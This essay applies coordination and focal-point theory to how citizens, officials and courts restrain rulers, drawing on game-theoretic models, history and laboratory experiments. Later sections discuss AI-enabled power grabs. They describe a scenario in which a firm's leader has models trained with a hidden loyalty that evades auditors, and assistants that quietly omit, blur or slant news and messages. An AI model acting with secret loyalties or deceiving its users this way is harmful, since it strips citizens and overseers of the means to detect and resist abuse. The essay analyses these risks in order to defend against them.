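If people can threaten to revolt when a ruler cancels an election, why don't they do without elections and threaten to revolt when she governs badly? The political scientist James Fearon gave an answer in a 2006 working paper, *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, and developed it in a 2011 article with the same title.

In Fearon's models, a ruler divides part of a fixed sum among the citizens every year and keeps the rest. The citizens can depose her if enough of them protest, but each protester loses something by protesting. Suppose the sum is 100, and everyone values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. If everyone can see the whole division, and protesters lose little enough, the citizens can hold the ruler to a bargain in which they get 90, she keeps 10, and they depose her if she shortchanges anybody. Fearon describes this as Weingast's game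 with more players, and elections would add nothing to it.

He then assumes that citizens see only their own shares, and that a protest by one person is too small for anyone else to notice. In any equilibrium without protests, the citizens now get nothing. If Ann were receiving a share, the ruler could take it without touching anyone else's. Ann could protest, but nobody would notice, so the ruler would lose nothing. The same is true of every other citizen.

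With an election, the citizens can get 90 again. Each votes for the ruler if he got his share and against her if he didn't. The votes are public, so they combine millions of private observations into one number that everyone can see. The citizens rebel if the ruler refuses to hold the election or to leave after losing it, and they don't need to know in advance what she did to anyone. Fearon stresses that the convention of voting at particular times is the public signal for rebellion. Everyone can see when election day passes without an election.

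Elections also save people from revolting by mistake. If citizens judge the ruler by how well they live, they can't easily tell a drought from theft. Without elections, they have to depose her after every bad year, because otherwise she could steal and blame the weather. If one year in ten is bad, they suffer a revolt every ten years on average, even under honest rulers. With elections, they can vote her out instead, and she leaves because she knows that they would otherwise rebel.

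As in the repeated game between Ann and Ben, there is always another equilibrium in which nobody ever protests and the ruler takes everything. Fearon's argument shows why people would find elections useful, but not whether a country with an electoral calendar will enforce it. Fearon acknowledges that subtle fraud or control of the media can give citizens different signals about the true result, leaving them to guess what others will do. He also notes that elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps that are each too small to be a clear signal.

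The published version adds a possible defence. If organisations can observe and announce how discontented people are, an incumbent may prefer to commit to fair elections rather than provide public goods under the threat of periodic revolts. But in Fearon's model, these organisations can reach the public. A dominant actor that carries their announcements could interfere with them in the same ways as with the election result.

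### Suppressed and forged signals

The crudest way to interfere with a public signal is to stop people from receiving it. Edmond notes that in January 2011, at the height of the protests against the Mubarak regime, all Google services were inaccessible in Egypt for five days. Egyptians could hardly fail to notice, and each could assume that the others had too. People may therefore learn something about a regime's strength from a visible act of suppression. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a policymaker who can intervene to make an attack less appealing. If people's private information is fairly imprecise, the signal sent by intervening helps a strong policymaker and hurts a weak one.

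A firm whose assistants answer people's questions could hide a court ruling without shutting anything down. If Ann asks what happened today, the assistant can leave out the ruling and tell her about something else, and she won't notice the omission. Hiding an election this way is much harder because people know when it is due. Courts often don't announce in advance when they will rule, and without a date, citizens can't tell whether a ruling has been suppressed or hasn't been made yet.

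A dominant actor can also replace the signal with a false one. In Edmond's model, the regime spends resources to make itself look stronger than it is, and media outlets compromise between reporting the truth and pleasing the regime, so the average report somewhat overstates the regime's strength. Citizens know that reports are inflated, but they can't see by how much.

Suppose *t* is 0.5, the regime's true strength is 0.48, just below the tipping point, and citizens take the reports at face value. If their signals typically err by 0.5, about 52% of them attack when the reports are honest. Raising the average report by 0.04 reduces this to about 48.4%, which is still enough to bring down the regime. If the signals typically err by only 0.01, about 98% attack when the reports are honest, and the same exaggeration reduces this to 2%, which saves the regime. When signals are precise, almost all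 of them are close to the average, so a small change in the average moves almost everyone across the cutoff.

The citizens in Edmond's model expect regimes to exaggerate, but the reports still mislead them somewhat. They could subtract the exaggeration if it were the same for every regime, but the amount depends on the regime's strength, and the weakest regimes don't exaggerate because they would fall anyway. If citizens could pool everything they knew, they would see through the propaganda, but each has to act on her own signals.

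Once there is enough information, the exaggeration helps the regime survive. Greater reliability, meaning that outlets put more weight on the truth, hurts the regime. Edmond finds that a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage increase in quantity, so an information boom that raises both equally is bad for the regime. He contrasts this with radio and mass newspapers under early twentieth-century totalitarian regimes, when quantity rose and reliability fell. A firm whose assistants supplied most people's news could produce the same combination, with plentiful, polished reports that all leaned slightly the same way.

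The possibility of forgery can also weaken genuine signals. In the stag hunt where lone challengers go to jail, Ann needs to be more than 8/9 sure that Ben will join her before she acts. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that he will mistake a real judgment for a fake and stay at home, she can be at most 4/5 sure. She will then stay at home too, even though nobody has believed a forgery.

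### Blurred signals

Blurring reduces a signal's precision without necessarily changing its average. In the example with a private precision of 4, a dominant actor can stop a coordinated attack by reducing the public precision from 10 to 4. People will still learn something from the signal, but it will no longer support a second equilibrium.

An assistant can make a court ruling's signal less clear in ways that look honest, using statements that may all be true. It can describe the judgment as "mixed", give a dissenting opinion as much space as the ruling, or mention that experts disagree about what the court meant. After an election, several organisations can confuse the signal by publishing different counts. Even genuine election monitors can do this, and Fearon cites the democracy scholar Thomas Carothers as saying that a proliferation of monitors often leads to confused signals.

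Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, simulated how a population comes to agree on what everyone knows. They mention an electoral commission declaring a winner as an example of common ground created from the top, but the people in their simulation build it in pairs. One person presents a version of some piece of information, and the other accepts or rejects it. The population was more likely to split into clusters with different versions when more competing versions were available. When many versions were available and people took silence as agreement, common ground could collapse altogether.

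The simulation makes it plausible that a dominant actor could break up a signal by adding versions of it and leaving people to argue over them. However, it used artificial agents, and Ye and colleagues also found conditions under which one shared version emerged however many alternatives there were. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) examines the same problem from the side of a regime's defender, who can choose any information policy, and analyzes which policy best prevents people from coordinating.

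Theories of constitutional resistance often leave out how people recognize a violation of the legal order. For example, in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) assume that everyone can clearly observe a violation, and acknowledge that this assumption excludes gradual erosion of democratic norms.

### The same news, delivered privately

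The hardest failure to notice occurs when everyone hears an accurate account of the judgment in a private conversation but doesn't know who else has heard it. In the game, this replaces the public signal with many private ones, and the tipping point returns to 1 − *t*.

Ann could tell Ben herself. Suppose any message between them has a small chance of getting lost. She forwards the ruling, and Ben confirms that he has it, but now he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived. If Ann confirms that it did, she doesn't know whether her reply arrived. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that in a game of this kind, no finite number of confirmations can support the risky action. Real people stop worrying much sooner, but as Ova points out, even approximate common knowledge needs some public event to start from.

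Ova, an independent researcher, applies this to personalised feeds in a preprint about why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its collapse. He contrasts these feeds with city squares, single-channel broadcasting and the Friday prayer networks of revolutionary Iran, where people could see who else was present or safely assume that others were listening. He assumes that a world of personalised feeds contains no public signal of overall discontent. It follows that, even without censorship, a million people can share a grievance and never be able to act on it together.

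Ova's conclusion is stronger than his formula supports. He writes that the whole range of strengths in which coordination was possible "goes quiet". But if *t* is 0.5, every regime with a strength between 0 and 0.5 still falls when signals are private. Private delivery protects governments of middling strength, and more of them when attacking is dangerous, but not governments close to collapse.

Ova concedes that his result comes from a game that people play only once. If they can attack again, everyone learns something about the regime from a failed attempt, and several equilibria can return without a court or an election. He also accepts that visible protest is a signal, as in Leipzig in 1989, where people could judge the size of the opposition from the weekly demonstrations. Ova agrees that feeds make individual acts of protest more visible, but argues that they hide how many other people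 are seeing the same thing. He cites evidence that social media and mobile phones have increased protest, and concludes that theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

Fearon's concessions apply less strongly to a firm that controls people's feeds. In his model, a protest matters to outsiders only if its visible size exceeds some minimum. A firm that seldom showed footage of protests would in effect raise that minimum, though this would have little effect on people who can see the crowd in person.

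*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the design of existing platforms. An algorithm assigns people to communities and shows them posts on that basis, but they can't see who else in their community has received or agreed with those posts. They may then mistake a narrow group's opinion for everyone's. The paper proposes labelling each post with the communities that broadly accept it and those that it divides. A label saying that most of the country had seen a judgment would help make the judgment public again, but people would have to trust the platform displaying it, and they have little reason to if the platform belongs to the dominant actor.

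### When a captured court approves

A public signal can also lead people to stay at home. Suppose again that *t* is 0.5 and the private precision is 4, and that the regime's true strength is 0.4. With private signals alone, the regime falls. If a court publicly approves what the regime did, and people take this as a signal, with a precision of 10, that the regime's strength is 0.7, there is only one equilibrium, and almost nobody attacks. Even people who still privately think the regime is weak stay at home, because they know that everyone else has heard the court.

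People shouldn't learn anything from the approval of a court that they know will approve everything, but they often don't know whether a court is like that. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that the government broke the law, and thinks the court is equally likely to be honest or captured. An honest court would approve every lawful act and one unlawful act in ten, while a captured court would approve them all. After an approval, Ann should be about 69% sure that the government broke the law. If she were certain that the court was captured, she would still be 80% sure. The approval lowers her estimate only because the court might be honest, so a dominant actor gains by letting a captured court occasionally rule against it on matters it doesn't care about.

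A court's approval can discourage resistance even when nobody believes the ruling is legally sound. If the government does something outrageous and every judge endorses it, people learn that the government can make judges do that, and they may reasonably conclude that it is strong. Approval can also become a focal point by habit, if people have stopped protesting after every such ruling in the past.

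Captured judges can also do less visible damage by narrowing what the law covers. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2023) models a society in which religious law specifies the right policy on some matters but not on others. Where the law applies, people can see that a ruler has broken it and can organise a revolt. The paper uses this to explain why Muslim thinkers, whose law covered much of public policy, wrote so little about councils or other institutions to restrain rulers. In an extension of the model, a ruler who wins over the jurists shrinks the area the law covers, so fewer of his acts count as transgressions. The historical explanation is open to argument, but the mechanism would work the same way for a firm that persuaded a court that its pricing or algorithms were outside the law's scope.

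A firm that carries the news can also announce a favourable judgment to everyone at once, in the same words, and leave an unfavourable one to come up in private conversations. Earlier rulers could do this only in part. Both reports could be accurate. Weyl and colleagues recall Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the poor get personalised news while the powerful all read the same newspaper. Here the same people would get both kinds of news, depending on how the court ruled.

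### What a signal needs to survive mediation

A signal is most likely to get past a dominant actor if people know when to expect it. Elections usually have known dates, and a court could do nearly the same by announcing the date of each important judgment well in advance and keeping to it. People would then notice if no judgment appeared that day. A firm could still hide the announcement of the date, but it would have to do so for weeks while lawyers, litigants and journalists were waiting.

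The result should also be short enough to repeat accurately. People can pass on "the government lost" more or less intact, but an AI assistant can easily blur a ruling that upholds two clauses and sends a third back to a lower court. Judges can't always avoid such rulings, but they can state plainly at the top who won. In the game, the error left after all the retelling must be small enough for the public precision to exceed √(2π*b*).

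People need to be able to check the result without relying on the dominant actor. Polling stations can post their counts on the door, so that anyone can add them up, and judges can read their decisions aloud in an open courtroom. Agreement among independent organisations also helps, but less so if they all get their data from the same firm or can reach the public only through its systems.

Besides checking a ruling or election result for themselves, people need to see that others have received it. This is easiest when they hear it at the same time in a place where they can see each other, such as outside a courthouse or at a count in a village hall, which requires no technology. In a country of many millions, the nearest substitute is probably a broadcast that people actually watch and know to be identical for everyone.

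A ruling or election result is useful as a signal only if people believe it could have gone the other way. For a court, the best evidence is that it has ruled against the dominant actor before, in cases that mattered to that actor. Such a record takes years to build. A court that has never ruled against the firm by the time the firm carries most of the news will find it much harder to start, because the public would have to learn of the first such ruling through the firm.

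## The officials who carry out orders

Ann and Ben and the crowds in the regime-change game are all outside the government. A ruler who wants to jail a critic without trial also needs people inside it to sign the warrant and make the arrest. If enough of them refuse or work slowly, as South Korean soldiers did at their parliament in December 2024, the order can fail whatever the public does. Some economists think such officials have done more than citizens to hold rulers back.

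González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008), in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, present this view as a rival to Weingast's. They call the people a ruler depends on *administrators*, a term that covers soldiers and tax collectors as well as feudal lords, self-governing towns and clans. Administrators have an advantage over other citizens because their defiance weakens the apparatus the ruler would use to punish them. On this view, rights go to the groups that have administrative power, and a constitution records which groups had it. The published version, *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, adds that constitutional rules often have no effect on the rule of law, which is a difficulty for a theory in which those rules coordinate resistance.

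### Venice and England

Their main evidence comes from Venice and England. From the ninth century, the free men of Venice elected a doge for life, and no formal rule limited his power once he was elected. Several doges tried to become dictators. They usually targeted members of a few great clans and left the wider population alone. It was usually the clans, acting together, who stopped them.

Formal limits came later, beginning with a reform of 1143 that gave the great families a council. In 1171 the Byzantines imprisoned thousands of Venetians living in their empire, the doge failed to free them, and an assassin killed him in Venice. The next year the citizens' assembly agreed to turn the families' council into a Great Council, which would supply the men who elected the doge. The Great Council divided the work of government among many boards with short terms and overlapping powers, so that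 each board had others watching it. Committees chosen by lot filled the important offices, and no family could have two members on the same committee. By the end of the thirteenth century, seats on the Great Council had become hereditary, and its members were using their control of overseas trade to enrich themselves.

In England, nobles supplied the Norman kings with soldiers, money and courts, and they sat in the king's council. As towns took on more administration, they gained seats too, and Edward I summoned them to Parliament in 1295. By the seventeenth century the Crown couldn't systematically abuse rights or raise taxes, and it was selling titles for money. The early Stuart kings got around this by using customs duties on growing overseas trade and the power to charter trading companies to bring in money without Parliament's help. A coalition in Parliament then fought to take those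 powers away.

González de Lara and colleagues think this account fits the facts better than one in which property owners finally coordinated against the Crown. Property owners were no more likely than others to oppose the king in the Civil War. Interest rates and land prices suggest that the risk of expropriation was low before, during and after the seventeenth century. Some of the worst abuses of property rights in English history came after 1688, when Parliament was stronger. They happened because the people Parliament represented were willing to take property from people it did not represent.

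The interest rate figures strengthen the case against North and Weingast's account of 1688, but the rest of the evidence is less decisive. Venice and England are the two Western states where constitutional government lasted longest, so they can't show how often powerful administrators failed to produce it. The definition of an administrator is also so broad that almost any group that successfully resisted a ruler would qualify.

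The two theories also have more in common than they appear to. The Venetian clans had to resist together, so each had to expect the others to join in. González de Lara and colleagues argue that an American president who refused to leave office would probably fail because he couldn't persuade enough administrators to cooperate, since each would expect the others not to. This is the same coordination problem, a stag hunt, with fewer players. Their modern example from Spain could also fit either theory. They credit the failure of the 1981 coup to conscripts who wouldn't support a rebellious officer, but the king also opposed the coup on television that night, so every soldier knew that the others had heard him.

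Administrators protect their own interests first. Poland-Lithuania also had a constitutional monarchy, but the aristocrats who ran the country used their position to impose serfdom. In a companion paper, *The Impact of Administrative Power on Political and Economic Developments*, Greif describes constitutional government as an equilibrium among the powerful. People without administrative power could expect little from it unless their interests happened to match those of the powerful.

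### Law as a signal to officials

The economist Kaushik Basu argued in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that a law is only ink on paper until people, including those who enforce it, expect each other to act on it. A driver keeps to the speed limit because she expects an officer to fine her if she speeds. The officer would fine her because he expects trouble from his superiors if he doesn't, and they expect the same from their own superiors or colleagues. A new statute gives none of these people any new strength, so it works only if it changes what they expect of one another. Law is therefore a focal point for officials as much as for the public.

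Dragu and Polborn modeled how this could restrain a ruler who gives the illegal orders himself. Each official in the model chooses how much effort to put into an order. For a lawful order, every official's best effort level is 2. Carrying out an unlawful order is risky because, if the ruler loses power, a later government may prosecute or dismiss the officials involved, and it will punish the most diligent hardest. The ruler is less likely to lose power if his officials work hard, so each official's risk depends on how hard the others work.

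In their numerical example, an official facing an unlawful order picks the effort *e* at which

2 − *e* = *T*(0.5 + 2*e*).

The left side is what an official gains now from a little more effort, and the right side is the extra punishment the official can expect later. *T* is the chance of being held to account, which falls as average effort *E* rises: *T* = 1/(1 + exp(4(*E* − 1))). Since all the officials face the same choice, each one's effort *e* ends up equal to the average *E*. Two stable outcomes are possible.

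| Order | Effort | Chance of later punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 2 | 0 |
| Unlawful, and officials expect each other to work hard | 1.88 | 3% |
| Unlawful, and officials expect each other to drag their feet | 0.59 | 84% |

The ruler gains 1 for each unit of officials' effort and loses 1 for each unit of distance between the policy he chooses and his favourite. If officials will work hard for him even when he breaks the law, he obeys it only when his favourite policy is no more than 0.12 beyond the legal limit. If they will hold back effort when he breaks it, he obeys even when his favourite is as much as 1.41 beyond the limit. The penalties are the same in both cases. Officials would have no reason to hold back without any penalty, but more than nine-tenths of the 1.41 depends on what they expect of each other.

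Officials can also settle on a limit that differs from the legal one. Suppose the law allows policies up to 1.8, the ruler wants 3, and officials expect each other to delay carrying out his orders only when he goes beyond 2. He does best by choosing exactly 2. A ruling that made the legal limit of 1.8 prominent might bring him back to it.

Dragu and Polborn illustrate the model with the Arab uprisings of 2011. The rulers of Tunisia and Egypt lost power when soldiers refused to use force against the crowds, while the rulers of Bahrain and Syria, whose soldiers were willing to use it, stayed in power. This is good evidence that rulers need soldiers, but it doesn't show whether the soldiers based their decisions on the law or on who they thought would win.

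### Replacing the people who could refuse

If officials are what holds a ruler back, automating his offices removes the people who would have resisted, so a court ruling has fewer people to coordinate. Citizens can still resist after automation if they are the ones restraining him, though they face a stronger opponent.

Dragu and Polborn's example has only human officials, but it can be extended to include machines. Suppose the ruler replaces some officials with machines that work at effort level 2 on every order, lawful or not. The machines raise average effort, which makes the ruler safer and lowers the risk for the remaining humans, so they work harder too. If machines do 10% of the work, foot-dragging is still possible, and the law can restrain a ruler who would like to go as much as 1.1 beyond it. At 12%, foot-dragging is no longer an equilibrium, and that limit falls to 0.1. The percentages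 come from invented payoffs and shouldn't be taken literally, but they show how a ruler might escape the law long before replacing most of his staff, since each official's willingness to hold back depends on how many others will.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace all the people a ruler depends on. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one person. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. The new ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

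One example of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior officials left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official then dismissed the prosecutor, but the departures showed the public that something was badly wrong, a warning they would not have had from an AI system that followed the order.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) develop this point for the American government. Human officials who refuse illegal orders have some legal protection against dismissal, and those who obey may face prosecution under a later president. They also have consciences, and some talk to the press, which is how Americans learned of the massacre at My Lai and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Unless a law required otherwise, an AI system would have none of these motives, and its makers would design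 it to keep government secrets. It could also act too fast for a court to stop it. DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's view that the real limit on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional".

In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders contrast the civil service, which new leaders find hard to steer, with an AI model, whose instructions an executive can easily change. They are writing about elected leaders, but when a government rents its model from a dominant firm, the firm may also be able to change the instructions, and officials might not find out.

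Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey only him. He tells these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, so that the models appear to serve their users while advancing his interests. These models then help build their successors. Governments and armies eventually adopt models with the same hidden loyalty, and outside auditors miss it because their AI is weaker than the firm's.

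All of this requires far more capable AI than existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, and they expect armies to be cautious about using it. O'Keefe and colleagues observed in May 2026 that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch, though they thought it eventually would. They also see benefits in a government that works better, and some favour a large role for AI in it. Reluctant officials can obstruct a lawful policy that people voted for as easily as an unlawful order.

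### Institutions that stay and stop mattering

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described how a country could lose control of its government without a coup. In her example, Americans still vote, and small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates. But these groups increasingly use AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Most people have no job and live on what the state gives them, so they vote for whoever offers the most. They are getting richer and have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

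80,000 Hours adds that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented workers pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid most of the tax. Customs revenue similarly let the early Stuarts manage without Parliament, but the merchants who paid it didn't also run the king's offices, as AI companies might run a government's.

A firm might not need to break any law to take control of a country. Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how likely it is, that an AI company with a lasting monopoly could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of a country's resources and became its government in practice. This is a worse problem for the theory of focal points than open defiance, because if the firm breaks no law, an honest court has nothing to rule against, and citizens and officials get no signal to resist.

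Qureshi found it hard to believe that people would give up political power they had fought for. Hadshar answered that they would still have the vote, but it would no longer have an effect. She also conceded that AI tools might help large numbers of people coordinate much faster, which could make the majority more powerful than it has ever been.

### Machines that follow the law

If officials restrained rulers by refusing orders, AI systems might be built to refuse too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed placing legal duties directly on AI agents and designing them to follow a broad range of existing laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the central rule, which is that an agent should refuse an illegal action even when it would serve the person giving the instructions. The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which has always assumed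 that human agents must obey the law while working for someone else. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents follow the law before giving them any official power.

Machines that reliably refused unlawful orders would restrain a ruler more than human foot-dragging does. If machines did all the work in Dragu and Polborn's example and put no effort into unlawful orders, the law would restrain a ruler who wanted to exceed the limit by up to 2, compared with at most 1.41 when his officials were human. Each machine's refusal would not depend on what the others were expected to do. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could be designed to comply automatically with court orders, which would give courts the force that Hamilton said they lacked.

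An AI system built to follow the law still depends on someone to tell it what the law is. If a dominant firm has captured the state, it can get a statute amended or win a favourable judgment, and a system that follows the law perfectly will carry out the result, including orders that might have sickened a human official. The firm can also mislead the system about the facts. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool, and they ask what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

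Existing law may also miss the harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at AI's speed and scale, and that legislators didn't write today's laws for the small decisions of billions of agents. A firm whose software delayed each of its critics' permits by a few days might not break any rule. More than forty scholars discussed these and other problems at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't claim that they reached a consensus.

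Checking a model for secret loyalties is hardest when the threat is the firm that trains it. That firm controls the training data and the code, and it may have the only AI good enough to find a secret loyalty. Hadshar also points out that a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power, and an audit that prevents secret loyalties would prevent that too.

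### A developer's own rules

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers include rules against helping with coups in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The AI company Anthropic did something similar in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It gives the same reason as Davidson and colleagues, that AI could replace people who might have refused to help.

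This is useful against a customer, such as a minister who asks the model to plan the arrest of judges. It is much weaker against Anthropic, or any other firm that adopted such a document, because the firm writes the rules, trains the model on them and can revise both. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining, understandably, because a model's values might have come out wrong. So if Anthropic's leaders wanted to seize power, Claude could refuse, but they could train a successor that would help.

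Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies keep internal models with few safeguards for research, and that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the most capable ones. A public rule about the company's customer product doesn't restrain these internal models.

Publishing the rule still has some value as a signal. If a firm deleted the rule, its staff and customers would all notice, and each would know that the others could see the change too. This would give them an occasion to object before anyone had seized power.

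### Staff who refuse

The firm's employees are the people most likely to object, since they are to the firm what the clans were to the doge. They are far fewer than a country's citizens, and many know each other, so they should be able to coordinate more easily. They may also see a transgression before any court does. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows that staff of AI firms can at least organise.

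But signing a letter is much easier than refusing an order, and a firm has ways to keep its staff from going further. It can pay them in shares, so that stopping profitable wrongdoing costs them money, and it can give the most sensitive work to people it trusts. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, some engineers ask for ethical limits on the system that will replace senior engineers. Management persuades the company that the limits would hurt productivity, and the system later follows instructions that are unethical but legal.

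Staff also lose their leverage as the firm automates its research. Davidson and colleagues think this could eventually leave only a few senior leaders with access to the best models. Employees who want to restrain the firm therefore have to act while it still needs them, when the danger is harder to prove and their colleagues are harder to convince. A statute could help by listing in advance the acts they should refuse to take part in, such as training a model with a hidden loyalty. Weingast thought the Bill of Rights gave the Whigs and Tories a shared list of this kind.

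González de Lara and colleagues recommend that reformers spread administrative power among groups that can check one another, as the Venetians did with their overlapping boards. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent providers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Hadshar would also give several branches of government access to the best systems. These measures could work while there are rival firms to buy from. But Davidson and colleagues warn that many different systems could have the same hidden loyalty if the same compromised AI had designed them. A government that bought from three suppliers would therefore gain little if all three had built their products with the dominant firm's AI.

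## Laboratory tests of coordinated resistance

Economists have paid students to play Weingast's game so that they could change one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical cases such as 1688. Cason and Mui ran eight versions of the game with 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They used the payoffs given earlier for the leader, Ann and Ben. Each student kept the same role for a whole session, which lasted at least 48 rounds, and usually earned 25 to 40 US dollars or 30 to 60 Australian dollars.

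In the instructions, the leader was "Person 1", and there was no mention of rulers or resistance. Person 1 picked one of four "earnings squares", and the two citizens then each chose X or Y. After every round, all three saw what the others had chosen and earned.

### Strangers who meet once

In the simplest version, students got new partners at random every round, so nobody could build an alliance or take revenge. A selfish beneficiary never challenges the leader under these conditions, so the leader should always transgress. In Cason and Mui's first experiment, from 2007, leaders left both citizens alone in only 7% of rounds.

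That figure rose to between 25% and 37% when the citizens could tell each other whether they intended to resist, depending on whether they sent these messages before or after the leader moved. In theory, the messages should have changed nothing, since a selfish Ben would break his promise. But some students evidently cared about more than their own earnings. Across all the versions, victims challenged about 30 to 60% of the time, and beneficiaries about 10 to 30%, although challenging always lowered a beneficiary's pay for that round. So some Bens will defend Ann at their own expense, but Ann doesn't know whether hers will. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith replicated the effect of messages in 2010 and found further evidence that some people care about more than their own earnings.

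The students playing citizens had much less trouble resisting together when the leader robbed both of them. Nearly half of these attempts came in the first ten rounds of a session, and the citizens together defeated 69% of those early attempts. Leaders learned quickly, and after round ten more than 95% of transgressions were divide-and-conquer.

### Playing again with the same partners

Weingast expected repetition to solve Ben's problem, since Ben would defend Ann now to keep her help later. Cason and Mui kept the same three students together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8, which takes eight rounds on average. The die version tests Weingast's prediction fairly directly, because a 7/8 chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 1/4 that Ben needs in Weingast's equilibrium. If the students had played that equilibrium,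 no leader would have transgressed.

The table gives the share of rounds in which leaders transgressed, leaving out the first 20 rounds of each session, when students were still learning.

| Partners | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Same until the die ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% |

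Without messages, students in the die version did only slightly better than those playing with strangers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only the students who stayed together for 50 rounds did clearly better. Repetition alone made an equilibrium without transgression possible, but most groups didn't reach it.

Results varied widely between sessions, so an average over six sessions is a rough guide. In five of the six die sessions without messages, leaders transgressed in at least 93% of rounds, but in the sixth they did so in only 40%. Where groups stayed together for 50 rounds and could send messages, citizens jointly resisted 89% of divide-and-conquer attempts in one session and none in another. A game with many equilibria could easily produce such differences, since students under identical rules can come to expect very different things of each other.

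Repetition did so little partly because leaders used it to punish beneficiaries who had challenged them. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games in which the leader transgressed at least six times. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary had challenged the leader's first transgression, and the leader made that person the next victim in eight. In another 13, both citizens had challenged it, and the leader made the beneficiary the next victim in 10. These counts leave out the games that leaders lost, but a statistical analysis of all the repeated games found the same tendency.

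Challenging the leader was still a beneficiary's best chance of stopping him. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried divide-and-conquer but ended up leaving both citizens alone, and in 26 of those a beneficiary had challenged him. In the die games with messages, joint resistance fell from 33% of divide-and-conquer attempts in the first three rounds combined to 16% in later rounds. Part of the drop is due to selection. Leaders who met resistance early often stopped transgressing, so later attempts came mostly from leaders whose earlier attempts had succeeded.

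### Hiding who resisted

To see how much the fear of punishment mattered, Cason and Mui ran another set of eight-round games in which they shuffled the citizens' labels every round. The leader could see that someone had defended the victim but couldn't identify that citizen in the next round. In these games, beneficiaries challenged 30.2% of the time, up from 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

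Challenging still cost a beneficiary the same amount in the current round, so the change must have come from what students expected to happen later. In games of the same length, private messages without anonymity raised joint resistance only to 16%. Anonymity seems to help at least as much as private messages, but six sessions of each are too few to rank them.

### What the messages did

In the versions with messages, each citizen saw the leader's choice and then sent the other citizen "X" or "Y". The leader knew they were communicating but couldn't see the messages. The following results for divide-and-conquer are totals across all four versions.

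| Who announced a challenge | Cases | Both then challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Ben learned little from Ann's announcement, since victims nearly always want help, but Ann learned much more from Ben's. A selfish Ben gains nothing by luring Ann into a challenge that he won't join, so if he says he will challenge, he probably means it. When he said he wouldn't, Ann could decide not to challenge either, and one-sided challenges fell from 28–42% of cases to 22–29%.

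The messages predicted resistance better than the citizens' behaviour in the previous round did. They were especially useful in groups of students who were about to play 50 rounds together and had no past behaviour to judge by. In the first round, messages raised joint resistance in these groups from 25% to 81%.

Citizens coordinated even better when they could write whatever they liked. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports joint resistance of 15% with more restricted messages and 58% with free-form ones. The free text mattered more than having several chances to state one's intentions. This suggests that a firm could quietly weaken resistance if people let its assistants summarise their messages. Ben may write an angry paragraph about how the firm has treated Ann, but if her assistant tells her only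 that he is "open to taking action", she misses most of what would have persuaded her.

Real resistance usually involves organisations, which might behave differently from three students deciding separately. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced each player with a group that had to decide together. The groups transgressed and resisted at the same rates as individuals, and communication still helped.

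### A leader who reads the messages

In the 2007 experiment, leaders could sometimes read the citizens' messages to each other. When they could, the citizens sent different messages, and the leaders used what they read to choose whom to rob. A message that the leader can read therefore exposes Ben as an open challenge would, but before he has done anything.

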